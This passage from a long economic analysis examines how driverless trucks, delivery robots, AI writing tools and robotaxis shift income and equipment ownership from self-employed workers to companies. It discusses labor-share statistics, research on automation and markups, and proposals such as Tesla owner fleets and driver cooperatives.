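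Carriers are next to own self-driving vehicles. Hirschbach Motor Lines signed a preliminary agreement in April 2026 to own and operate 500 Aurora trucks, with deliveries from 2027, according to Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026). Aurora is moving in the opposite direction from Uber. It is buying some trucks to prove that its system works, but wants its customers to buy the rest. It has good reason to limit its own purchases, since it lost $244 million from operations in the first quarter on revenue of $1 million. Aurora told shareholders that its capital spending would peak in 2026 and fall significantly the next year.

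None of the customers Aurora names is an owner-operator. The reason is partly scale, but the arithmetic for a single truck isn't inviting either.

### Can an owner-operator outlast a driverless truck?

A driverless truck's advantage is that it doesn't have to stop for a driver to sleep. Aurora's trucks for the carrier Werner average over 4,000 miles a week, which Aurora puts at more than 225,000 miles a year, while OOIDA's members averaged about 102,000 miles. One driverless truck can therefore do the work of 2.2 owner-operators and spread its price over more miles.

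Oliver Wyman's *Owner-Operators’ Outsized Impact On US Trucking Rates* (2025) estimates that many owner-operators with paid-off trucks run them for less than $0.80 a mile before paying themselves. The table applies $0.80 to every truck. It also assumes invented prices of $200,000 for a driverless truck and $150,000 for an ordinary one, paid off over five years at 10 percent.

| Per mile driven | Carrier with an Aurora truck | Owner-operator, new truck | Owner-operator, truck paid off |
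|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel, repairs, insurance and other running costs | $0.80 | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| Truck | $0.23 | $0.39 | $0 |
| Aurora's fee | $0.85 | $0 | $0 |
| Total before the driver's pay | $1.88 | $1.19 | $0.80 |
| Left for the driver at a freight rate of $1.88 | | $0.69 | $1.08 |
| Driver's pay per year | | $70,000 | $110,000 |

If driverless trucks pushed freight rates down to what they cost to run, an owner-operator could still make a living, and a much better one with a paid-off truck. But rates have been lower than that. Oliver Wyman puts the spot rate, the price of a single load on the open market, at $1.72 a mile in May 2025 after allowing for empty miles. At that rate, a carrier using Aurora's subscription would lose 16 cents a mile. Diesel has since become more expensive, which raises costs for driverless trucks as well as owner-operators. FreightWaves' *ATBS* (2026) reports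 that many owner-operators were spending about $350 more a week on it, roughly 18 cents a mile at their usual mileage.

Owner-operators could therefore hold on for years by accepting less, as the handloom weavers did. The pressure would come when the truck wears out and the owner has to decide whether to borrow for another. Aurora could also cut its fee, since it expects its second generation of driving hardware to cost less than half as much as the first.

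The same figures show why an owner-operator is unlikely to buy a driverless truck and stay home. At 225,000 miles a year and a rate of $2 a mile, the truck would earn about $26,000 a year beyond its costs, but at $1.72 it would lose $37,000. An ordinary swing in freight rates could therefore ruin the owner of one truck, while a large carrier could absorb it more easily.

Driverless trucks are still few. Roush, which fits Aurora's equipment to International trucks, aims to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). A year's output would cover the mileage of about 2,200 owner-operators, or 1.3 percent of self-employed heavy-truck drivers. The effect will be uneven, though. Hirschbach's chief executive, Richard Stocking, said Aurora's system would take the longer,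 less desirable routes. Owner-operators have traditionally had their largest share on long hauls, even after on-board computers made it easier for carriers to use their own drivers.

Concentration among carriers could stay very low. Unlike robotaxis, driverless trucks don't need to be near one another to find work, and a carrier that subscribes to a driving system doesn't have to develop one. Software would be the concentrated part of the business. On the figures above, Aurora would collect 45 percent of the cost of every mile without owning a truck. That share should shrink if Kodiak and other developers offer carriers a real choice. Volvo and its partners launched a service in Texas in the fall of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026), but Volvo also builds trucks for Aurora's system, so its entry may not add an independent developer.

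### Couriers and sidewalk robots

In the years before delivery robots arrived, delivery shifted toward worker-owned capital. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics counts 19,200 self-employed couriers in the United States in 2012 and 138,700 in 2022, as services such as Uber Eats, Instacart and Amazon Flex signed up people with their own vehicles. Their share of all couriers rose from about 20 to 64 percent. The rest are employees, including UPS and FedEx workers and Amazon drivers in Amazon-owned vehicles. The apps thus shifted the cost of delivery vehicles from companies to workers, and replacing those workers with robots would shift it back to companies.

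How much capital a courier stands to lose depends on the vehicle. Someone who delivers groceries by car, like a ride-hailing driver, has a $25,000 asset and perhaps a loan. A bicycle courier in a city center may have $1,500 tied up in an electric bike. Sidewalk robots are slow and carry little, so they are best at delivering a meal or two over short distances, which is mostly cyclists' work. They will therefore probably replace the couriers with the least capital first. Drones compete more with cars because they can cover several miles of suburb in a few minutes.

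The companies that operate delivery robots generally own them. Serve Robotics, which Uber spun off in 2021, said in December 2025 that it had built over 2,000 sidewalk robots. It takes orders from both Uber Eats and DoorDash, the largest American food-delivery app, much as a courier can. DoorDash has also developed its own robot, Dot, so it could run both the app and the robots. Alphabet's drone company, Wing, delivers for Walmart stores. A courier could not realistically buy a drone and do the same, because flying parcels beyond the pilot's sight requires federal approval.

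Delivery robots would barely change the number of sellers, because customers already order through a few large apps and the robots don't add a new one. Ownership of the vehicles would become more concentrated while the concentration of sales stayed the same, as happens when Waymo's cars work through Uber. The shift is at an early stage. Even if each of Serve's robots did as much work as a courier, 2,000 of them would equal about 1.4 percent of the self-employed couriers counted in 2022. Robots also can't climb stairs, so customers have to come down to meet them.

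### Freelancers, whose main asset is a skill

A freelance writer's equipment is a small expense. A $1,500 laptop paid off over three years at 10 percent costs about $600 a year, or 1.2 percent of earnings for someone who makes $50,000. If the work disappears, the laptop is still useful and there is seldom a loan to repay. The main loss is the value of a skill that may have taken ten years to build. Mill owners took over weaving with their own looms, but nobody takes ownership of the writer's skill, and the writer can't sell it to cover the rent.

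The best evidence on demand comes from job posts on a large online freelancing platform. In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Demirci, Hannane and Zhu analyzed nearly 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023, a period that includes ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They compared jobs that AI could do more easily, such as writing and coding, with jobs that rely more on manual effort, such as audio and video services. Both groups should respond similarly to a weak economy, so a gap that opens after ChatGPT's release is probably due to AI.

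Within eight months, freelance job posts for writing and coding had fallen by 21 percent relative to the comparison group. Writing posts fell most, by about 30 percent. After image-generating AI arrived, posts for image work fell by 17 percent. More freelancers competed for each remaining writing or coding job, but those jobs were more complex and paid somewhat better, which suggests that clients were doing the simple work themselves with software.

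The comparison has limits. Clients might have posted less because they gave more work to freelancers they already knew. People who lost writing jobs might also have moved into the comparison group's trades, though that would affect the number of applicants more than the number of posts. An earlier study of the platform Upwork by Hui, Reshef and Zhou, *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), found smaller effects. Freelancers in the most exposed occupations got about 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 percent less. Both results can be right, because that study followed established freelancers, while the other study counted all the jobs clients offered. Hui and colleagues also found that a strong record did not protect freelancers, and that the best may have lost more.

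Both studies cover only the first months after ChatGPT's release. Today's models can finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day, so the current effect is probably larger, at least for work a client can describe in a few sentences.

### Who owns the computers that do the writing?

An AI model that writes an article runs in a data center full of specialized chips. Fortune reported that Anthropic's November 2026 securities filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That would buy nearly 600 million laptops at $1,500 each, though the comparison only illustrates scale, since the spending is spread over years and serves all kinds of customers, not only those who used to hire freelancers.

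A company can also commit to spending on computing power without owning it. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, which own the machines. The developer controls the model and sets its price, while the cloud company bears the loss if the chips go out of date early, unless a long contract passes that loss to the developer. A fund that owned robotaxis would be in much the same position as the cloud company.

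Freelancers, however, can rent the technology that could replace them, which neither the weavers nor the drivers could easily do. A freelance programmer can get one of the leading models for perhaps $20 a month, less than half the monthly cost of the laptop, and needs no permit, depot or investor. On this view, access to the technology matters more than owning it, and a worker with a cheap subscription may be better off than one who owns an expensive truck.

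Whether that makes up for the lost work depends on demand. Suppose a translator charges $100 for a document that takes four hours, or $25 an hour, and AI reduces the work to one hour of checking. If competition pushes the price down to $40, the translator earns $40 an hour. But 100 documents a month now provide 100 hours of work instead of 400. To keep every translator busy, clients would have to order four times as many documents, raising their total monthly spending from $10,000 to $16,000. That can happen, as it did with cloth when yarn became cheap. If clients order only twice as many, translators lose half their hours.

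Cheap access also helps the freelancer's competitors. Clients can rent the same model and skip the freelancer, and millions of people who never learned to code or translate can rent it and compete for the work. Easy entry also drove down weavers' pay before there were many power looms. Workers can charge for the use of scarce equipment, but they can't charge much for a subscription that everyone has. Freelancers keep an advantage where clients can't judge the result themselves or want somebody to be responsible for it, as with a contract translated for a court.

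Small software and translation businesses could multiply, because one person can now do what used to take a team, while the number of firms supplying their AI models may shrink. Those models come from a few developers, which can raise prices, withdraw a model or sell a finished product directly to a freelancer's clients. But a freelancer can switch developers within minutes, far more easily than a carrier could refit a truck. Some models are also free to download, and the smaller ones run on an ordinary laptop that the freelancer owns. They are weaker than the best rented models, but they limit what developers can charge for routine work.

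## Does income move from labor to capital, and do the statistics show it?

Self-employed drivers and freelancers earn mixed income, which pays for both their labor and their equipment, so statisticians have to decide how much of it to count in the labor share. When a company's machine replaces one of these workers, profits and payroll wages replace the mixed income. The measured loss to labor therefore depends on how much of the worker's earnings statisticians had counted as labor income.

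### One fare under four accounting rules

Suppose a passenger pays $20 for a ride. The platform keeps $7, and the driver spends $3 of the remaining $13 on fuel, repairs and insurance. Economists divide up value added, which is what a business sells minus what it buys from other businesses. Here it is $17, made up of the platform's $7 and the driver's $10. (The amounts are invented, and the example treats the platform's $7 as income from capital, although a real platform pays staff out of it.)

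A robotaxi then takes over the trip at the same fare. Its operator buys $4 of electricity, parts and insurance, so value added is $16. It pays $3 in wages to cleaners, mechanics and remote assistants, which makes labor's share 19 percent. Those wages are on a payroll, so they are easy to count. The driver's labor income is harder to pin down:

| How the driver's earnings count | Labor's part of the $17 | Labor share with a driver | Change when a robotaxi takes over |
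|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all, because only employees' pay counts | $0 | 0% | up 19 points |
| As labor, minus $3 for the car | $7 | 41% | down 22 points |
| Entirely as labor | $10 | 59% | down 40 points |
| As hours worked, valued at employees' pay | $15 | 88% | down 69 points |

Gollin (2002), in *Getting Income Shares Right*, showed how much this choice affects comparisons between countries. Employees' pay is a small part of income in many poor countries, where many people are self-employed. Gollin corrected for this in three ways that resemble the other rows of the table, and the corrected labor share in most countries was between 65 and 80 percent.

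Deducting something for the car is the most realistic rule for a driver. In the Minnesota data, the cost of buying the car was about 35 percent of what the driver kept after running costs, close to the $3 in $10 assumed here. The last row assumes a 25-minute trip and employees who cost $36 an hour, so the driver's labor income comes to $15 on a trip that brought in $10, which implies that the car lost $5.

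On the realistic rule, labor income falls by $4, from $7 to $3, but the driver's household loses all $10. Of that $10, $3 goes to the operator's employees, $1 to its suppliers and $6 to the owners of the fleet, who now receive $13, compared with the $7 the platform used to receive. Half of the owners' $6 gain was already capital income, because the driver earned it on the car. The labor share doesn't change when that $3 moves from a household to a company.

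The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics uses the rule in the last row. It has to estimate the labor pay of self-employed people, and it assumes they earn the same per hour as employees in the same sector (technical notes to *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin concluded in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013) that about a third of the fall in the published labor share up to that time was an artifact of this method.

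Depreciation, the value that equipment loses as it ages, also affects the comparison. Part of the $13 that the robotaxi's owners receive has to go toward the next robotaxi. If $5 of it covers the car's loss of value, and $2 of the driver's $10 did the same, labor's share of the remaining income falls from 47 to 27 percent. Labor's share is higher in both cases than it was before subtracting depreciation, and the drop is slightly smaller. When equipment loses value quickly, capital's share of income overstates what its owners can spend.

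### The official figures in 2026

The labor share in American nonfarm business was 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. That figure is preliminary and is due to be revised on December 8. The share was 63.9 percent in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a November speech that it stayed between 60 and 65 percent after World War II and began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026).

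Calculated on the current basis from the bureau's indexes of labor costs and prices, the share was about 56.5 percent in 2017, 54.5 percent in 2024 and 53.9 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Roughly two thirds of the decline since 2000 had therefore happened by 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains behind the falling share largely predate the AI boom.

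The share did not recover over the summer, although the headlines could give that impression. The bureau originally reported 52.8 percent for the second quarter, but its revised indexes imply about 53.4 percent.

The past year's decline in the labor share has an ordinary explanation, at least in part. Output per hour rose 2.1 percent while hourly pay rose 1.0 percent after consumer price inflation, and that gap accounts for about two thirds of the decline. The rest occurred because the prices businesses received rose faster than the prices consumers paid. Business prices rose at a yearly rate of 7 percent in the second quarter, during what Fortune describes as a spring and summer of oil-driven inflation. Higher oil prices raise some producers' income right away, while wages adjust later if at all.

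The Commerce Department has a different measure, which covers the whole economy and counts only what employers pay employees, the rule in the first row of the table. By this measure, workers' pay and benefits fell to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), and 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which they make up less than half. If robotaxis replaced self-employed drivers, the bureau's measure would fall because the drivers' estimated pay would disappear, while the Commerce Department's would rise because the cleaners and remote assistants are employees.

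A complete takeover of ride-hailing by company fleets could easily go unnoticed in the national figures. In the second quarter of 2025, Uber paid drivers and couriers worldwide at a rate of about $83 billion a year. If half of that went to Americans, and all of that half became capital income, the labor share in nonfarm business would fall by less than 0.2 percentage points. (This assumes a GDP of a little over $30 trillion, of which nonfarm business produces 76 percent.) The share has fallen by nearly five times as much in the past year.

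### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo, now at Yale, have developed the most widely used model of how automation changes labor's income. They describe the case for it in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). Producing anything takes many tasks, and firms assign each one to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Total pay is then:

**Total pay = value added × labor share**

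When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it lose that work, and labor's share of income falls. This is the displacement effect. But automation also lowers costs, so output grows and firms need more workers for the remaining tasks. This is the productivity effect. Technology can also create new tasks for people, which raises the labor share again.

In the simplest version of the model, the labor share equals the share of tasks that people do. Suppose people do 60 of 100 equally important tasks and value added is $100, so total pay is $60. Machines then take over six of those tasks at 30 percent lower cost. Output rises by only about 2 percent, because the savings apply to a small part of production. Labor's share drops to 54 percent, and total pay falls to about $55. For total pay to return to $60, people would need about five new tasks, or output would have to grow by 11 percent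 instead of 2.

Acemoglu and Restrepo call a machine "so-so" if it replaces workers while hardly lowering costs. A Waymo Ojai is so-so on the earlier estimates because it costs about as much per paid mile as a Minnesota driver. Replacing the driver with an Ojai would move income to the car's owner without making rides cheaper. A $30,000 robotaxi would cut the cost by 28 percent, which leaves more room for lower fares and more rides, and for riders to spend the savings on other things people produce.

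Acemoglu and Restrepo also use the model to estimate that displacement reduced US labor demand by 0.48 percent a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks added back 0.47 percent. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement rose to 0.70 percent a year and new tasks added back only 0.35 percent. By these estimates, automation sped up by more than the creation of new work slowed down.

Nobody observes these tasks directly, so Acemoglu and Restrepo infer displacement mainly from falls in the labor share within industries, after allowing for changes in wages and the price of capital. If an industry's labor share fell because its firms gained the power to charge more, they would count some of that fall as automation.

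The model also doesn't account for who owns the machines. A ride with a driver combines a human task (driving) with a capital task (supplying the car). Automation turns the driving into a capital task, but the car counts as capital before and after, whether it belongs to the driver or to Alphabet.

### Other reasons why labor's share has fallen

Labor's share of income may have fallen because large firms with low labor shares grew. Suppose one firm pays 70 percent of its value added to workers and a rival of the same size pays 40 percent, so labor's share in the industry is 55 percent. If the second firm grows to four fifths of the industry, labor's share falls to 46 percent, although neither firm has changed how it divides its income. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (David Autor, David Dorn and colleagues, 2020) found that this kind of shift between firms accounts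 for most of the decline in the United States, and that the labor share fell most in industries where sales became most concentrated.

Labor's share can fall without sales becoming more concentrated. If robotaxis took a quarter of the trips in the invented ride-hailing example, labor's share would fall from 41 to 36 percent, but ride sales would become less concentrated, as in the earlier example, because the market started with only two sellers. The national pattern, in which labor's share falls as concentration rises, comes from industries that started with many sellers.

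A second explanation is that firms with less competition can raise prices further above their costs. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, estimated that the average American markup over marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, rose from 21 percent in 1980 to 61 percent. If prices rise and wages don't, labor gets a smaller share of the revenue.

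But markups are hard to interpret when a business has large fixed costs. An Ojai costs $0.94 to run for each paid mile, or $1.85 including the price of the car. A company that charged $1.85 would have a 97 percent markup over running costs but make no profit. Automation shifts costs toward overhead, and other economists have found a much smaller rise in American markups when they count overhead as a cost.

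*Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (Barkai, 2020) avoids that problem by estimating the return investors need on their capital and subtracting it, along with wages, from income. The remainder is pure profit. In American corporations outside finance, the shares of income needed for wages and for this required return both fell over about 30 years, while the profit share rose. Automation alone doesn't easily explain this, because firms that replace people with machines should spend more on machines.

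The result depends on what counts as capital. Suppose $6 of the $13 that the robotaxi's owners receive is the ordinary cost of financing and replacing the car. The other $7 is pure profit if the driving software counts as free, but it could equally be a return on years of research. Barkai argues that unmeasured capital of this kind is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but a statistician would still have to decide how to treat Waymo's software.

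The distinction matters more when the software comes from abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig 2026) models an economy where machines earn a competitive return and the AI's owner collects a rent, meaning income above that return, as a license fee. The main simulations hold the rent at about an eighth of output, and that share roughly doubles if the rent grows with automation. In the fare example, if a British robotaxi company paid $4 of its $16 to an American developer, only $12 of value added would remain in Britain. Labor's share in the British figures would be 25 percent instead of 19, although the workers still earned $3.

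Housing is a third explanation. In *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, Rognlie (2015) found that housing accounted for the long-run rise in capital's share of income, net of depreciation, in large rich economies. Official statistics count both the rent that landlords receive and the rent that homeowners implicitly pay themselves, and almost none of this is pay for work. Housing cannot explain much of the decline in the bureau's labor share, though, because the bureau's measure of business output excludes owner-occupied homes. It is more relevant to the Commerce Department's figure, which covers the whole economy.

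Economists have also blamed trade, weaker unions and an aging population. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin thought the leading explanation for the decline they studied was that American firms had moved labor-intensive production abroad. Several of these causes probably worked together, so the 11-point fall since 2000 is not a reliable measure of automation's effect.

### Automation can make large firms larger

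Automation may be what made large firms grow, so their growth is not necessarily a rival explanation. Suppose a new machine saves $2 per task but costs $1 million a year however much a firm uses it. A firm that does 500,000 tasks a year breaks even. One that does 5 million saves $9 million after paying for the machine, so it can cut its prices and take customers from smaller firms.

*Not a Typical Firm* (Hubmer and Restrepo, 2021) builds a model around this kind of fixed cost. As equipment gets cheaper, large firms automate first and their labor shares fall. The typical firm is small and keeps using people, so its labor share doesn't fall and may rise. The model reproduces a puzzling pattern in American data, where the labor share of the whole economy fell but the typical firm's did not.

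*Automation and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Firooz, Liu and Wang, 2022) presents evidence that industrial robots contributed to the growing dominance of the largest firms. In their model, a firm can use workers alone or pay a fixed cost each period to use robots as well. Larger firms pay this cost, become more productive and expand. As in the data, their share of sales grows faster than their share of employment, because robots do some of the additional work. They also raise their markups as they grow. Firooz and colleagues find that a modest subsidy for automation would still leave society better off, because the productivity gains exceed the losses from higher markups.

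Both papers concern technology that each firm has to install for itself, at a fixed cost. That cost is extreme for robotaxi companies developing a driving system, but a small firm that rents an AI model by the month hardly faces it at all. The AI developer bears the fixed cost instead, so the papers' reasoning predicts concentration among developers and implies little about their customers. The direct evidence comes from factory robots and may also be a poor guide to AI, which spreads through software subscriptions much faster than robots spread through factories.

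### Could a smaller labor share mean higher wages?

A lower labor share doesn't have to mean lower pay, since a smaller slice of a larger income can be worth more. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, make the strongest version of this argument. Their starting point is that the average hourly wage equals the labor share times output per hour:

**wage = labor share × output per hour**

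If output per hour is $100 and labor's share is 60 percent, the wage is $60. Cutting the share by 1 percent, to 59.4 percent, lowers the wage to $59.40 if nothing else changes. But technology that lowers the share also affects output. Autor and Kausik estimate that in the United States, output per hour would rise by about 3.4 percent, so the wage would rise by 2.4 percent, to about $61.40.

They prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, where doubling all labor and capital doubles output, the labor share of income that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per hour worked. They then fit a standard production function to data on the United States from 1954 to 2019 and on eleven other rich countries from the mid-1990s. In all twelve, labor's share was above the wage-maximizing level. They estimate that the falling share produced about 16 percent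 of the growth in American real wages. In the other countries as a group, the share rose slightly, which held wage growth back by an estimated 6 percent or so.

The argument assumes that new technology or more capital caused labor's share of income to fall. Autor and Kausik acknowledge that wages would go down if firms with market power caused it. That is a large exception, given the evidence on markups and the small number of companies that sell rides. They estimate that a 1 percent fall in labor's share raises wages by 2.4 percent if automation causes it and lowers them by 1 percent if higher markups do. The two effects cancel out when markups cause about 70 percent of the fall. The decline therefore lowered American workers' wages if Barkai is right that higher markups explain it, but clearly raised them if markups explain only a third of it.

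There is a more basic problem with the estimate, which has to do with units. In the simplest case of the formula, a 1 percent fall in the labor share changes the wage by this percentage:

**labor share × ln(capital per hour worked) − 1**

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With a labor share of 62 percent and $180 of capital per hour worked, which are close to the American averages, the formula gives a gain of 2.2 percent. If capital is measured in thousands of dollars, the same $180 becomes 0.18, its logarithm is negative, and the formula gives a loss of 2.1 percent, even though only the unit has changed. The full formula also includes a term for how easily capital can replace labor, but the change of unit still reverses the sign at any commonly estimated value of that term.

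The reason is that the calculation changes the labor share while holding overall productivity fixed, and what "fixed" means depends on the unit chosen for capital. Autor and Kausik convert yen and kronor to euros, which makes the countries consistent with one another but doesn't solve this problem, because the euro is also an arbitrary unit. The theorem still holds, and automation can raise wages while lowering labor's share. But showing that it has done so, and by how much, requires better evidence than this formula.

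The result also concerns the average wage. Autor and Kausik point out that wages could still fall in some sectors and that inequality would rise because few people own much capital. A raise for the average worker does little for a driver who loses $10 on a trip. Barr was more hopeful in a July speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026). He said that AI might help lower- and middle-income workers most by making them more productive. That could happen for people who use AI in their jobs, but not for a driver who loses their job to a robotaxi.

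### Who receives the income from capital

Most households own a car, but company shares are much less widely held, and the income from a robotaxi fleet goes mostly to shareholders.

The richest tenth of American households own 88 percent of household stocks held outside retirement accounts, according to Liverance (2026), in *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead*. International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026) reports that the richest 1 percent own more than half of America's stock wealth. The bottom half of households held 1.1 percent of corporate equities and mutual fund shares in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED database.

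If the owners' extra $6 from the robotaxi trip went to American households in proportion to these holdings, the richest tenth would receive about $5.28, the next 40 percent about 65 cents, and the bottom half about 7 cents. Previously, the driver's household received $3 for the use of its car, though it may have owed part of that to a lender.

The Federal Reserve estimates those shares by combining quarterly totals for the whole economy with a household survey taken every three years, according to its *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*. It interpolates between surveys and forecasts after the latest one. The figure for early 2026 probably relies on the 2022 survey, since results from the 2025 survey came out later in 2026. The shares also leave out retirement accounts, which overstates the concentration somewhat because many middle-income families hold most of their stocks there.

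*Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly* (Beren, 2026) reports that 19.0 percent of families owned stocks directly in the 2025 survey, a smaller share than in the previous survey. The rising market made existing owners richer, and the typical holding among these families rose by 83 percent, to $30,000. Moving income to capital that few people own would likely produce this pattern, although the stock market rose for many reasons besides automation.

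*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models how concentrated ownership affects the gains from automation. Households in the model differ in skill and wealth and can't fully insure themselves against losing their skills. Only 45 percent of the rents from automation reach domestic households through the shares they own. That income partly protects people who have low skills but a lot of wealth.

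Bayraktar compares economies with and without automation under two sets of assumptions. In the optimistic case, automation raises productivity a great deal and makes little existing equipment obsolete, and total consumption is 18 percent higher than without automation. Among low-skilled households with little wealth, though, average consumption is 17 percent lower, because their wages fall and they own almost nothing that gains in value. In the pessimistic case, automation replaces more low-skilled work and makes more existing equipment obsolete, and total consumption falls by about half.

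Bayraktar chose many of the parameters to create contrasting scenarios, so neither result is a forecast. Changing a single assumption, whether AI makes it easier or harder for workers to gain skills, nearly doubles consumption in the pessimistic case at the same level of automation. The model also assumes competitive wages, so it may understate the losses in trades where only one or two companies hire. Its most useful result is that poor households end up worse off even in the optimistic case, where the economy as a whole grows richer.

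## Could drivers, small investors or the public own the machines instead?

Households that own a car but few shares gain little when a fleet's owners collect the income that drivers used to earn. Some proposals would spread ownership of the machines more widely, while others would tax part of the income without changing ownership.

### Lending your own robotaxi to a network

Tesla has promised this option for a decade. In 2016 its chief executive, Elon Musk, described a network through which owners could make extra money by renting out their Teslas (Fortune, 2016). In July 2025 he expected to add customers' cars to the robotaxi service the following year, but admitted that his team hadn't "thought hard" about the details (Fortune, 2025). The date has since moved again. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, told investors in October that customers' cars would get driverless software around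 the second quarter of 2027, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*. Older Teslas can't run that software on their current computers, and the company has not said whether it will upgrade them for free. Tesla has the same target date for adding the first customer-owned Model Ys to its fleet, but it hasn't explained what owners would earn or how insurance would work, according to Mehrotra (2026) in *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet*.

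In November 2026 Tesla began inviting selected customers to buy a Cybercab for $29,990 plus a compulsory $299 a month, which covers the driving software, routine maintenance and roadside assistance, but not insurance. The sales agreements, obtained by Muller (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab*, bar owners from selling the car without Tesla's permission and require those who do to pay at least $50,000. Owners generally can't lend the car to anyone unless they ride along. Tesla decides where the car may drive, can change those areas later, and can disable the car remotely.

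These buyers can't earn money with the car either. The terms rule out ride-hailing, delivery and even Tesla's own network, according to TechSpot's *Tesla is selling the Cybercab to private buyers, but it won't move* (2026). Tesla can raise the monthly fee on 30 days' notice, and because the car has no steering wheel, an owner who stops paying can't use it on public roads. An owner-operator can leave one carrier and haul for another with the same truck, but a Cybercab owner can use the car only as long as Tesla allows it.

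The table shows one day for an owner's car if Tesla did let owners join. The car drives 70 miles for the network, 40 of them with passengers, who pay an invented fare of $2 a mile. The insurance cost is the analysts' lower estimate, and the cleaning cost is also theirs.

| Per day | Tesla keeps 25% | Tesla keeps 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Fares | $80.00 | $80.00 |
| Tesla's share | $20.00 | $40.00 |
| Insurance, cleaning and electricity | $26.60 | $26.60 |
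| Left before the cost of owning the car | $33.40 | $13.40 |
| Price of the car over five years, plus the monthly fee | $31.50 | $31.50 |
| Owner's gain or loss | $1.90 | −$18.10 |

Musk suggested in 2019 that Tesla would keep 25 to 30 percent of robotaxi fares. At that rate, an owner who bought the car only to earn fares would roughly break even, while a family that wanted the car anyway would come out $33 a day ahead. This is the strongest argument for private fleets, because they use cars that would otherwise sit in a driveway.

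Such an owner also has little bargaining power. Once the family has the car, they do better lending it out than leaving it parked as long as their share of the fares covers the $26.60 of running costs. Tesla could therefore take up to two thirds of the fares before the family would do better to withdraw the car. An Uber driver facing the same offer could switch to Lyft, but a Cybercab owner can't, because of Tesla's terms and because Lyft's safety standard for driverless cars would exclude vehicles that rely on cameras alone, as EVwire reports.

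Tesla can also build its own cars, which further limits the owner's share. Private cars are most useful at the weekend peak, but a $30,000 car that works only ten hours a week has a capital cost of about $15 per hour of use, so Tesla has no reason to pay an owner much more than that.

The nearest comparable offer is from Lyft (2025), which announced a plan with Tensor, a carmaker in San Jose, to make Tensor's Robocar "Lyft-ready" so that private owners could put their cars on Lyft's network. Engadget's *Tensor's Robocar will be 'Lyft-ready' out of the factory* quotes the companies' pitch that the car would earn income instead of losing value while idle. The car would still lose value, and would lose it faster with more miles. The first deliveries were due in late 2026, and owners could earn only where regulators permit driverless operation. The companies disclosed no financial terms, but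 Lyft reserved hundreds of the cars for its own fleet, according to Carrier Management (2025). Owners would therefore compete for rides with Lyft, which also assigns them. Uber has talked about entrepreneurs with a garage or two rather than families lending out a car.

Tesla is looking for those entrepreneurs too, and in September 2026 it posted a form for people interested in buying a fleet of Cybercabs or providing charging and parking sites. Axios' *Entrepreneurs could hold the key to Tesla's Cybercab plans* compares the idea with Amazon's delivery program, in which more than 4,000 independent businesses run vans and hire drivers while Amazon supplies the customers and the technology. One group of those businesses recently organized to seek better terms, though Amazon says the vast majority are profitable. A Cybercab buyer might spend hundreds of thousands of dollars, and then Tesla could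 change the payments or add its own cars to the same streets.

Lambert (2026), in *If a Tesla Cybercab fleet were profitable, Tesla wouldn't sell you one*, argues that Tesla would keep the cars if they made money, and notes that buying Teslas on a similar pitch bankrupted the Dutch leasing company MisterGreen. The argument goes a little too far, since fast-food chains franchise profitable restaurants so that local owners will look after them. A robotaxi gives a local owner less to look after, though, so Tesla would gain mainly by having the buyer take the loss if demand disappoints.

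### Cooperatives and reserved permits

Drivers could instead pool their money to buy robotaxis. The Drivers Cooperative, which launched a ride-hailing app in New York in 2021, belongs to its drivers and set its commission at 15 percent, well below what they were used to paying Uber. Its members own the app together but supply their own cars, whereas members of a robotaxi cooperative would need to own the cars together and rent the software. Union Cab in Madison, Wisconsin, is a closer model, because its workers have owned the company and its cabs since 1979.

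A hundred robotaxis at $30,000 each would cost $3 million. At Waymo's number of rides, they would replace about 140 full-time drivers, so each driver's share would be $21,400, less than the average Minnesota driver's car costs. If a lender covered 70 percent, each driver's deposit would be $6,400. With Ojais at $125,000, the deposit would be about $26,800, which few drivers have. Credit is therefore a serious barrier now but could become a modest one if robotaxi prices fall to $30,000.

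Income is the harder problem, because drivers who are used to living on their labor would own a small investment instead. A 10 percent return on $21,400 is $2,140 a year, and the lender would take much of it. The cooperative could offer at most 19 jobs in cleaning and repair, based on the ratio Fortune reported.

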